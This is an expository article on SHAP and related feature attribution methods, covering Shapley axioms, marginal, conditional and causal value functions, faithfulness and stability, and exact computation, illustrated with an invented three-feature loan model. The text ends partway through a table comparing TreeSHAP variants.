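# SHAP and related feature attributions: how faithful and stable they are, and whether they can guide model correction

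## Shapley values and what an attribution claims

A feature attribution method gives each input feature of a trained model a number for its share in one of the model's predictions. The best-known method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which computes these numbers using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that lenders, hospitals and public agencies use such numbers to justify decisions to the people affected, to guide human reviewers and to show that they comply with regulation.

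A model here is a function that a computer has fitted to past records. It takes a list of input values, called features, and returns a number, called the prediction. If the model chooses among several classes, the number is its score or probability for one of them. Some models are short formulas that a person can read, while others combine thousands of decision trees or millions of network weights. Attribution is post-hoc, meaning that it is applied after training to a model that was not designed to be self-explanatory. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes attribution from both interpretability and explanation. It treats interpretability as a property of the model, namely how far a person can predict or audit the model's behaviour from its structure, and explanation as a wider category that also includes rules, similar cases and counterfactuals.

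Attributions can be positive or negative. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives an example in which a simple model puts one Titanic passenger's chance of survival at 67%, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Her sex accounts for the rise, while her third-class ticket and, slightly, her being an adult lower the prediction.

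That is a local attribution, since it concerns one prediction. A global attribution describes a feature's weight across many predictions. The usual method is to average the absolute values of the local attributions over a set of records, so that positive and negative shares do not cancel. Local attribution is easier, because a complex model, unlike a linear one, has no single set of coefficients that holds for every record. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, gives this as the reason for describing complex models one prediction at a time.

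### The loan model

An invented loan model, small enough to work by hand, will serve for the examples. It predicts an applicant's risk of default in percentage points:

$$f(m,h,p) = 10 + 20m + 10h + 20mh$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and $h$ is 1 if the applicant has high debt; otherwise they are 0. The last term is an interaction, 20 points that the model adds only when both are present. A third input, the postcode $p$, equals $m$ in every record, but the model does not use it. The lender's records look like this:

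| Missed payment $m$ | High debt $h$ | Postcode $p$ | Share of records | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 60 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10% | 30 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 20 |

The applicant in question has $m = h = p = 1$ and a risk of 60.

### Dividing one prediction

A record with zeros everywhere has a risk of 10, so the features must account for 50 of the applicant's 60 points. Resetting only the missed payment to zero lowers the risk to 20, a drop of 40, and resetting only the high debt lowers it to 30, a drop of 30. These drops add up to 70 rather than 50 because both include the 20 points of the interaction.

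Resetting one feature at a time can also give every feature zero credit. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's example is a model that returns 1 when at least one of two inputs is 1. If both are 1, resetting either one doesn't change the output, so each gets zero credit even though together they determine the output.

The Shapley value avoids both errors by adding the features one at a time, crediting each with the change in output when it is added, and averaging that credit over all possible orders. Shapley (1967) described this average in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a model, the players are the features, and a coalition is the set of features treated as known while the others are treated as removed. The value function $v$ gives the model's expected output when only that coalition is known.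 In this first calculation, removed features take their values from the baseline, which is the all-zero record. This gives $v(\varnothing) = 10$, $v(\{m\}) = 30$, $v(\{h\}) = 20$ and $v(\{m,h\}) = 60$.

| Joining order | Path of the output | Missed payment adds | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, then debt | 10 → 30 → 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Debt, then missed payment | 10 → 20 → 60 | 40 | 10 |
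| Average | | 30 | 20 |

Three features can be added in six orders, but the postcode changes nothing wherever it is added, so the six reduce to these two orders, each occurring three times. The 50 points split into 30 for the missed payment, 20 for the debt and 0 for the postcode.

The general formula for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

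$N$ is the set of all $n$ features. The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that leaves $i$ out, including the empty one, and $|S|$ is the number of features in it. The square bracket holds the marginal contribution, the change in expected output when $i$ joins $S$. The fraction weights this change by the share of the $n!$ possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For the missed payment there are four such coalitions. The missed payment adds 20 to the empty coalition (weight 1/3), 20 to postcode alone (weight 1/6), 40 to debt alone (weight 1/6), and 40 to debt and postcode together (weight 1/3). The weighted sum is 30.

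The 30 attributed to the missed payment is the average of two effects. Erasing the missed payment from this applicant's record would lower the model's output by 40, while erasing it for an applicant without high debt would lower the output by 20. The average doesn't describe any change that someone could make to the record.

An attribution is also not a causal effect. A causal effect is how the prediction would change if something outside the data changed the feature, including all the consequences of that change. For instance, paying on time might have left the applicant deeper in debt, which the attribution doesn't account for. Sarpong and Commey argue that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. They add that users rarely state these assumptions and that the data satisfy them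 even more rarely.

A feature's global attribution is its mean absolute attribution across all records. By the same calculation, an applicant with only a missed payment gets 20 points for it, one with only high debt gets 10, and one with neither gets 0. Weighted by each group's share of the records, the mean is 0.4 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 14 points for the missed payment and 0.4 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 9 for debt. These averages don't show that a missed payment is attributed 30 points when debt is high and 20 when it isn't.

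### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

Many rules could split 50 points between two features. The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko present as attempts to define a fair division.

| Axiom | In words | Formula | In the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The attributions add up to the full output minus the output with nothing known | $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ | 30 + 20 + 0 = 60 − 10 |
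| Symmetry | Two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same attribution | If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ without $i$ and $j$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$ | In the term $20mh$ taken alone, $m$ and $h$ get 10 each |
| Null player | A feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero | If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i = 0$ | Postcode gets 0 |
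| Additivity | The attributions for a sum of two games are the sums of the attributions for each | $\phi_i(v+w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$ | (20, 10) from $10+20m+10h$ and (10, 10) from $20mh$ make (30, 20) |

Shapley proved that exactly one rule, the formula above, satisfies all four axioms on every game. The loan model shows why. Its game is the sum of three pieces: 20 points when the coalition contains the missed payment, 10 when it contains the debt, and another 20 when it contains both. Within each piece, the features it requires are interchangeable and all others are null players, so efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom require an equal split among the required features. By additivity, each feature's total is the sum of its shares, which gives 20 + 10 for the missed payment and 10 + 10 for the debt. Every game decomposes in this way. Game theorists call the sizes of the pieces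 Harsanyi dividends, and a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares of the dividends it helps produce.

The main substantive choice is therefore to split interactions equally. Štrumbelj and Kononenko justify this by saying that an interaction would not exist without each of its members, which makes them equally responsible. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) doubt that fairness among players is very relevant to models, and they describe a large family of rules that weight the joining orders unequally and still satisfy efficiency. If the missed payment always joins first, the loan model's split becomes 20 for the missed payment and 30 for debt, which reverses their ranking. Someone who believed that missed payments lead to debt might prefer that order, and Il Idrissi and colleagues cite a proposal to choose the orders by an assumed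 causal structure. Equal weighting is a reasonable default for someone with no such belief, but nothing in the model favours it.

Other axioms lead to the same formula. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young, 1982) replaces additivity and the null-player axiom with a single condition, strong monotonicity. This requires that if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same from one game to another, that player's share must not fall. Only the Shapley value satisfies this condition together with symmetry and efficiency. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that it is enough to apply the axioms to games built by adding and subtracting the given game's own subgames. This answers the complaint that a lender with one model has no reason to care about every conceivable game.

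Efficiency is harder to give up. Without it, a whole class of rules remains, called semivalues. *Value Theory without Efficiency* (Neyman, Dubey and Weber, 1981) fully characterises them for games with finitely many players. One semivalue, the Banzhaf value, gives every coalition the same weight. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) reports that it has computational advantages for tree models and often ranks features much as the Shapley value does, though its shares generally don't add up to the prediction. They do add up in the loan model, because no interaction there involves more than two features. For a 20-point interaction among three features, the Banzhaf shares would total only 15 points.

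### The game that the theorem takes for granted

The theorem determines how to divide the payoff in a given game, but not which game to use. This was a minor limitation for Lloyd Shapley, who introduced the value in 1953, because the economic setting of his examples determined what each coalition was worth. In one example from 1967, a landlord owns a cornfield and the other players are peasants without land. A coalition that includes the landlord is worth the crop its peasants can grow, and a coalition without the landlord is worth nothing. Shapley still warned that a single number per coalition does not always describe a game adequately, for example when players can make threats that would also hurt the player who carries them out.

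A predictive model comes with no such numbers. The loan formula has no output for an applicant whose payment history is unknown, so whoever computes the attribution has to invent one, and that choice can change the result. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who has also missed a payment but has low debt, and whose risk is 30. There are now 30 points to divide, and all of them go to debt and none to the missed payment. This answer and the earlier one both satisfy all four axioms. Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude more generally that the axioms govern only how coalition values are combined, and that no rule for combining them can repair a badly chosen value function.

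The early history of the method is largely a series of choices about how to remove features. In 2009, Štrumbelj, Kononenko and a co-author removed them by retraining the classifier once for each subset of features.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) used a single trained classifier and averaged its output over all possible values of the missing features, weighting each value equally. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits their paper with introducing Shapley values as a way to explain single predictions.

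SHAP itself dates from 2017, when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that six existing methods had a common form. Each replaces the model, near one prediction, by a sum

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $M$ is the number of features, and $\phi_0$ is the base value, the output expected when no feature is known. They then set three conditions. Local accuracy is efficiency under another name, missingness gives zero to features absent from the input, and consistency is close to Young's monotonicity. Only Shapley values meet all three, so any method in the class that yields other numbers must break at least one of them.

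Lundberg and Lee's result holds "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning a given way of removing features. They defined removal by the model's expected output given the known features, then offered an approximation that treats features as independent to make the calculation manageable. When features are correlated, the definition and the approximation are different games. The postcode illustrates this difference. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that a feature the model ignores is guaranteed an attribution of zero only when the method fills in removed features without regard to the known ones.

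### Faithfulness, stability and plausibility

Satisfying the axioms does not show that an attribution is good, and "good" may refer to any of three properties.

Faithfulness is how well an attribution matches what the model does when its inputs or parts change. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines it more ambitiously as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers rely on proxies that make different assumptions and whose results can vary with the task and the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open validation problem. The first definition can be tested. For example, an attribution that gave the postcode 25 points would fail, because changing the postcode never changes the loan model's output.

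Stability is how little an attribution changes when the calculation is rerun, the input changes slightly or the model is retrained. These are separate properties, so a claim of stability means little unless it specifies which one. Reruns can give different results because most SHAP software estimates its values by sampling. Hwang and colleagues explained one adverse credit decision twice with the same model, and the two lists of the top three features had none in common. An exact calculation with a fixed value function would have returned the same numbers both times.

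Plausibility is how convincing an attribution looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. Part of the original case for SHAP rests on it. Lundberg and Lee asked people recruited online to divide credit in two small problems, with 30 people answering one and 52 the other, and compared the most common answers with the output of three methods. In the first problem, a sickness score was 5 with either fever or cough alone but 2 with both. SHAP matched the human answers much better than the other methods did. The result has some value because the participants understood the models, which were simple. It shows that people divide credit much as Shapley did, but it cannot show that SHAP values describe a complicated model that no participant could have understood.

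A constant explanation shows how these properties differ. Suppose a program prints "missed payment 50, debt 0, postcode 0" for every applicant and every model. Its output is perfectly stable in all three senses, and a loan officer may well find it convincing, but it carries no information about the model because the program never uses the model.

Faithfulness can require an attribution to change sharply when the input barely changes. If the lender records debt as high above some threshold, one more euro of debt can turn $h$ from 0 to 1. For an applicant with a missed payment, the share of the missed payment then rises from 20 to 30. The attribution jumps because the model's output does, and a smoother attribution would hide the interaction.

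An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful does the most harm when someone acts on it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that this combination may be the worst case when an explanation has legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, arguing that a convincing explanation for a wrong prediction is more like a lie than an innocent mistake.

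Making attributions more stable can also change what they measure. When Hwang and colleagues replaced randomly drawn comparison records with a few cluster averages, the attributions varied less from run to run but could diverge sharply from those computed with the full training data. The averages define a slightly different game, so the divergence does not necessarily mean the arithmetic is wrong. But a lender would be mistaken to read the result as a comparison with its actual past applicants.

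## Deciding what it means to remove a feature

Like the loan formula, most models cannot run with an input missing. To estimate what the model would predict from the debt alone, an analyst fills in values for the other inputs, runs the model, and usually averages the output over many sets of values. The value function depends on how the analyst chooses those values. The cluster averages of Hwang and colleagues showed that changing the background data changes what SHAP estimates, apart from the noise that a small sample adds.

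Four value functions cover most of the literature. In the formulas, $x$ is the applicant's record, $\bar S$ is the set of features outside the coalition $S$, $b$ is a baseline record, and $X$ is a random record from the background data.

| Value function | $v(S)$ | Source of the missing values |
|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | $f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$ | One chosen record |
| Marginal | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ | Any background record, whatever the known values are |
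| Conditional | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | Background records that share the known values |
| Causal | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$ | What would follow if someone brought about the known values in the world |

The $do$ in the last row is Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable by intervention, as opposed to observing it.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls the marginal and conditional rules by far the most common in practice, and also describes two rarer ones. The uniform rule draws each removed feature's value evenly from its whole range, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did. The product-of-marginals rule draws each value separately from that feature's own distribution in the data. In the loan records every feature equals 1 half the time, so these two rules coincide. Both start from a mean risk of 30, which would be the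 true mean if debt and missed payments were unrelated, and they give the missed payment 17.5 points and debt 12.5.

### The loan model under marginal and conditional SHAP

When no feature is known, marginal and conditional SHAP both start from the mean risk in the records, 33. The applicant's risk is 60, so both methods divide the remaining 27 points among the features.

| Known features | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
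|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 33 |
| Missed payment | 45 | 54 |
| Debt | 40 | 52 |
| Postcode | 33 | 54 |
| Missed payment, postcode | 45 | 54 |
| Missed payment, debt | 60 | 60 |
| Debt, postcode | 40 | 60 |
| All three | 60 | 60 |

In the second row, marginal SHAP weights the risks of 60 and 30 equally because half of all records have high debt, which gives 45. Among applicants who have missed a payment, 80% have high debt, so conditional SHAP gives 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54. When only the postcode is known, the marginal expectation stays at 33 because the model doesn't use the postcode. The conditional expectation rises to 54 because, in these records, everyone with a postcode of 1 has missed a payment.

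The Shapley formula turns these coalition values into attributions, shown here beside those from the all-zero baseline:

| | All-zero baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 10 | 33 | 33 |
| Missed payment | 30 | 16 | 8.3 |
| Debt | 20 | 11 | 10.3 |
| Postcode | 0 | 0 | 8.3 |

Marginal SHAP averages single-baseline attributions, one for each background record. Compared with an all-zero record (40% of the background), the applicant's missed payment gets 30 and his high debt gets 20. Compared with a record that has only high debt (10%), the missed payment gets 40 and debt gets 0. Compared with a record that has only a missed payment (10%), the missed payment gets 0 and debt gets 30. The remaining 40% of records are identical to his, so they contribute nothing. The weighted averages are 0.4 × 30 + 0.1 × 40 = 16 for the missed payment and 0.4 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 =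 11 for debt.

Conditional SHAP ranks debt first because the missed payment and the postcode carry the same information and split the credit for it. If the lender deleted the postcode column, conditional SHAP would give the missed payment 14.5 and debt 12.5, so the missed payment would rank first again.

The same thing happens with real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to data from 25,535 participants in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the list of features to explain. Marginal SHAP gave it no importance, but conditional SHAP gave it some and reduced the shares of the other features.

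### The case for marginal SHAP

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal rule, which Lundberg and Lee used only as an approximation to the conditional rule, is the right definition. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Debt and missed payments may affect each other in the applicant's life, but typing a 1 into the missed-payment field doesn't change the debt field. The effect of setting the inputs in $S$ is therefore $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, the marginal value function. Computing it doesn't require knowing how the true features affect each other.

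Their simplest example has two binary features that are always equal and a model that returns the first one. When both are 1, conditional SHAP gives half the credit to the second feature, which the model doesn't use. The null-player axiom still holds, because it applies to the game and not to the model. In the conditional game for the loan, learning the postcode raises the expected risk from 33 to 54, so the postcode is not a null player.

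Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi had already noticed the problem in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. According to Sarpong and Commey, they catalogued at least four different Shapley values for the same prediction. They proposed an axiom about the model itself, called Dummy, which requires zero attribution for any feature whose value never changes the output. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that marginal Shapley values always satisfy this axiom.

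Sundararajan and Najmi also objected to averaging over records. Suppose a model adds two independent inputs and both equal 2. If 2 is a common value for one input and a rare value for the other, the two get different attributions even though the model treats them identically. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value further from its average does more to explain why the output is far from its average. That seems right for a method that starts from the average, but the attribution then describes the background population as well as the model.

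### The case for respecting dependence

Marginal SHAP evaluates the model on records that could not exist. When it fixes the applicant's missed payment and fills in the rest from random records, half of the results combine a missed payment with a postcode of 0, a combination that never occurs in the lender's data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a handwritten digit in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Keeping some of the digit's pixels and taking the others from random digits produces images that resemble no digit. Training never constrained the model's behaviour on such inputs, so its output may be arbitrary.

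The loan model is harmless in this respect, but adding the term $40m(1-p)$ shows what can go wrong. The term is zero for every record, because $p$ always equals $m$, so every prediction stays the same. Marginal SHAP now gives the missed payment 26, debt 11 and the postcode −10, while the conditional attributions don't change. A programmer might want to know about the new term, since a data-entry error could make it nonzero, but the applicant has no use for an explanation in which his postcode lowered his risk.

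Frye and colleagues also show that marginal SHAP can hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature. If $p$ replaces $m$ throughout the loan formula, every applicant still gets the same risk, but marginal SHAP now gives the postcode 16 and the missed payment 0. A lender could make the reverse substitution to reduce a forbidden feature's attribution to zero. In a similar test on census data, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict income, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The fine-tuned network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, yet its marginal attribution for sex was zero. Conditional attributions were similar for both networks.

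Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, applied this argument to lending. They trained a model of mortgage default on 28 features taken from customers' bank transactions, many of them strongly correlated, and estimated both conditional and marginal attributions. The two agreed closely for features almost independent of the rest but could differ widely for strongly dependent ones. For one customer, the same group of features raised the predicted risk most under the conditional method and lowered it most under the marginal method.

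Nobody knows the correct attributions for that customer, so the case shows only that the choice matters. The simulations on each side don't settle the choice either, because each one measures how well software estimates a definition that its authors had already chosen. Aas and colleagues measured error against the exact conditional Shapley values and found the conditional estimates more accurate. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and measured error against each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly what marginal SHAP computes for a linear model.

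Frye and colleagues have a better test, because its correct answer doesn't depend on either formula. They generated points with 20 features that normally agree with one another, then made outliers by reversing the first five. The detector they trained found every outlier. An explanation counted as correct if those five features received the five largest attributions. Marginal SHAP failed for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level, while conditional SHAP failed far less often. Marginal SHAP failed mainly because it splices records together, which created new outliers during the calculation. One could argue that the detector was right to flag those spliced records and that the attributions described the detector's behaviour correctly, but in the failed cases they still gave a wrong answer to anyone who wanted to know what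 was odd about the original point.

### True to the model or to the data

Chen and colleagues use two experiments to argue that supporters of marginal and conditional SHAP have different goals, since marginal SHAP is true to the model and conditional SHAP is true to the data.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, reset up to ten of them to their means in that order, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was guaranteed because the model is linear in the log-odds and a feature's marginal attribution is the amount the log-odds change when that feature is reset. The experiment still fairly illustrates the problem with conditional SHAP here, since an applicant who relies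 on it might change a feature that the model doesn't use.

The second experiment considered a scientist who wants to learn about nature rather than about one fitted model. Chen and colleagues took the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Marginal SHAP gives zero attribution to a gene the lasso dropped, even if that gene is one of the 40. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes, but so did marginal SHAP applied to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation for the lasso took six hours.

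Conditional SHAP also requires the distribution of the removed features given the features that remain, for every coalition. With many features, few or no records match the remaining values exactly, so the analyst has to fit a second model to estimate these distributions, and errors in that model affect the attribution. The lender has only eight coalitions and can count records instead.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) is less conciliatory than Chen and colleagues and calls the choice between the two value functions a catch-22. When features are dependent, neither function both gives unused inputs a value of zero and tests the model only on realistic records. The two functions give the same values if the features are independent.

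### Causal value functions

Conditional SHAP uses the dependence between features in both directions. Learning of a missed payment raises the expected debt, and learning of high debt raises the expected number of missed payments, even if only one causes the other. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) regards this as a fundamental flaw whenever features are correlated.

Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values in 2020. Like Janzing and colleagues they use the $do$ operator, but they apply it to the features in the world, so an intervention can have consequences for other features. The analyst must say which features cause which. Suppose that the postcode affects neither of the other two features. Three assumptions about those two then give three different answers:

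| Assumption | $v$(missed payment) | $v$(debt) | Missed payment gets | Debt gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments cause debt | 54 | 40 | 20.5 | 6.5 |
| Debt causes missed payments | 45 | 52 | 10 | 17 |
| An unrecorded factor, such as job loss, causes both | 45 | 40 | 16 | 11 |

In the first row, bringing about a missed payment also makes high debt more likely, so the expected risk rises to 54, as in the conditional game. Bringing about high debt has no effect on past payments, so the expected risk rises only to 40, as in the marginal game. If high debt causes missed payments instead, the ranking of the two features reverses. If they share a common cause, neither affects the other, so the result is the same as in the marginal game. The postcode gets zero credit in all three cases, but it would get some if living in a certain area caused people to miss payments.

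Bucur (2025), one of Heskes's co-authors, considers a linear model that uses only the second of two features, where the first influences the second. An attribution can give the first feature none of the credit for this indirect effect, half of it, or all of it as the root cause. Causal SHAP is the only one of the four that is meant to explain how the applicant's circumstances led to the score. It requires a causal diagram, which a lender rarely has. The lender also cannot tell from the records which of the three assumptions is true, because all three are compatible with the same table of shares.

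### The scale of the output

A classifier's output can be a probability $q$ or its log-odds, $\ln(q/(1-q))$. Both rank applicants in the same order, but equal changes in probability can be unequal changes in log-odds. A one-point rise in risk adds 0.70 to the log-odds when it is from 1% to 2%, but only 0.04 when it is from 50% to 51%. A feature that acts mainly on low-risk applicants will therefore look more important on the log-odds scale, which can change the global ranking of features.

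In the loan model, marginal SHAP on log-odds gives the missed payment 0.81 and debt 0.54, close to the same 60:40 split as before. The starting value is different because the mean log-odds correspond to a risk of 28% rather than 33%. The interaction also accounts for a smaller share of the increase from the all-zero record. It makes up 40% of the rise in risk (20 of the 50 percentage points) but only 17% of the rise in log-odds.

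Aas and colleagues point out that some of the attributions for a probability can add up to less than 0 or more than 1, which favours log-odds. They add that people find log-odds contributions hard to interpret, and they treat the choice as more practical than mathematical. An applicant will understand percentage points of risk more easily. A developer may prefer log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds up its terms. Whoever publishes the attributions has to state the scale, because software may use either.

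### Encoding and grouping features

SHAP divides credit among the columns it receives, so data preparation affects the result. Hwang, Bell and colleagues tested this in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), using US census data with age and race as the sensitive features. Age was the most important feature in one person's income prediction, with a weight of 0.99. They then kept the same model but grouped ages into 12 bands and replaced each exact age in the explainer's input with its band's median. The weight fell to 0.37, and age dropped to fifth place.

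They then searched for the age bands that would best hide the importance of age. Age fell sharply in the rankings, while the attributions still added up to the right predicted class for at least 88% of people. In a task about public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race to nearly zero. An auditor who received only the prepared data would see no sign that anything was wrong. In separate experiments, they retrained the model on each new encoding, and age moved by as many as 20 places for some people. Part of that movement may be faithful, because a model that sees only broad age bands uses age differently.

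One-hot encoding causes a related problem for categorical features. It splits each feature into several columns of zeros and ones, so smoking status might become "smoker" and "non-smoker". Both columns can receive credit for the same fact, and marginal SHAP can create a person who is both or neither. Hwang and Bell's team add up the columns' attributions to get a total for the original feature.

*groupShapley* (2021) treats a group of features as one player, which can give a different result from adding up their separate attributions. Under conditional SHAP, the attributions for the missed payment and the postcode add up to 16.7, against 10.3 for debt. If the two features join the coalition as a single player, they get 14.5 and debt gets 12.5. Those are the figures from before the postcode column was added, so grouping has removed the effect of the duplicate. Marginal SHAP gives 16 and 11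 either way. Aas and colleagues add up attributions within clusters of correlated features, which makes them easier to read but leaves the effect of duplicates in place.

### Matching the value function to the question

Users' preference for one version of an attribution is poor evidence that it leads to better decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight value functions in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. None of the eight reliably improved the accuracy of the reviewers' decisions. Yet reviewers found the product-of-marginals version clearest, and conditional attributions raised the odds of greater confidence by 58% compared with no explanation. The choice of value function therefore has to depend on the question the attribution is meant to answer.

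| What someone wants to know | Value function | Missed payment, debt, postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Why does this applicant score higher than one particular record? | Single baseline (here all zeros) | 30, 20, 0 |
| How does the model use its inputs, compared with applicants in general? | Marginal, all records | 16, 11, 0 |
| Why did this applicant fail where others passed? | Marginal, approved applicants only | 32, 16, 0 |
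| What does each fact reveal about the score? | Conditional | 8.3, 10.3, 8.3 |
| How did the applicant's circumstances produce the score? | Causal, if missed payments cause debt | 20.5, 6.5, 0 |

The third row assumes that the lender approves anyone with a risk of 20 or less. Comparing the applicant with the people it approves fits a refusal letter better than comparing him with everyone, 40% of whom have his exact record. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues included a value function of this kind. Its explanations concentrated on the fewest features, but reviewers rated them confusing.

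Marginal SHAP is the better default for finding faults in a model, provided that someone checks whether the result depends on impossible records. It is not enough for detecting proxies. The postcode's marginal attribution of 0 and its conditional attribution of 8.3 are both correct, because the model never reads the postcode but its scores differ sharply between the two areas. Deleting the postcode column would not change any applicant's score. To reduce the difference between areas, the lender would have to change how the model uses missed payments.

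## Computing SHAP values and the related attributions

The three features of the loan model form eight coalitions, few enough to work through by hand. Each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions, so 20 features form 1,048,576. Marginal SHAP with 100 background records runs the model 100 times per coalition, so one exact explanation takes about 105 million runs.

Exact computation is feasible for small, fast models. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) timed the exact routine of the shap library, the standard SHAP software, on small neural networks with 100 background records. On a graphics card, it took a median of nine seconds or less for problems of up to $2^{20}$ coalitions and ran out of memory on everything larger. Computing time also adds up over many records. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on the same type of card to explain 9,000 credit records,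 each with only ten features and therefore 1,024 coalitions.

### Why no fast method works for every model

The efficiency axiom shows why exact SHAP values are hard to compute in general. The attributions add up to the prediction minus the mean prediction, so anyone who can compute them can also compute the mean. Suppose a model returns 1 when its yes-or-no inputs satisfy a logical formula and 0 otherwise, and all combinations of inputs are equally likely. The model's mean output is then the share of combinations that satisfy the formula, so anyone with its SHAP values could count those combinations. Computing exact SHAP values is therefore #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as this kind of counting, and no known algorithm solves #P-hard problems in a time that stays manageable as the input grows.

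Guy Van den Broeck and co-authors proved that computing exact SHAP values is #P-hard in general, a result that Boetius and colleagues cite for neural networks. Van den Broeck's team also showed that, when the features are independent, computing SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing the model's mean output. Both tasks are then easy for linear regression and decision trees but #P-hard for the probability that a logistic regression returns. The log-odds of a logistic regression are linear in the features, so both tasks are easy for them.

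Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, point out that even guaranteeing estimates within a fixed percentage of the true Shapley values is NP-hard. Practical methods therefore either exploit the structure of one kind of model or estimate the values with a weaker guarantee.

### Linear models and trees

For a linear model, the exact marginal SHAP value of a feature is $w_i(x_i - \bar x_i)$, its coefficient times the difference between its value and its background mean, so no sampling is needed.

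A decision tree sends a record through a series of tests to a leaf, which holds the output. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, so by additivity its SHAP values are the sums of the trees' SHAP values. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether a record gets there, so an algorithm can process many coalitions at once. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and co-authors published in 2018, takes time of order $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves in a tree and $D$ the greatest depth. Going through every coalition takes time of order $TL2^n$. For 1,000 trees of depth 6 with 64 leaves each and 20 features, TreeSHAP reduces the number of steps from 67 billion to 2.3 million.

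TreeSHAP has two variants with different value functions. The interventional variant fills in removed features from background records and computes marginal SHAP exactly for those records, in time proportional to their number. The path-dependent variant needs no background records. When it reaches a split on a removed feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training records that took each one.

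Path-dependent TreeSHAP, usually described as an approximation to conditional SHAP, gives results that depend on how the tree is arranged. The loan formula can be written as a tree that splits first on the missed payment or first on debt. Both trees predict the same risk for everyone.

| | $v$(missed payment) | $v$(debt) | Missed payment gets | Debt gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, missed payment first | 54 | 40 | 20.5 | 6.5 |
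| Path-dependent, debt first | 45 | 52 | 10 | 17 |
| Interventional, either tree | 45 | 40 | 16 | 11 |

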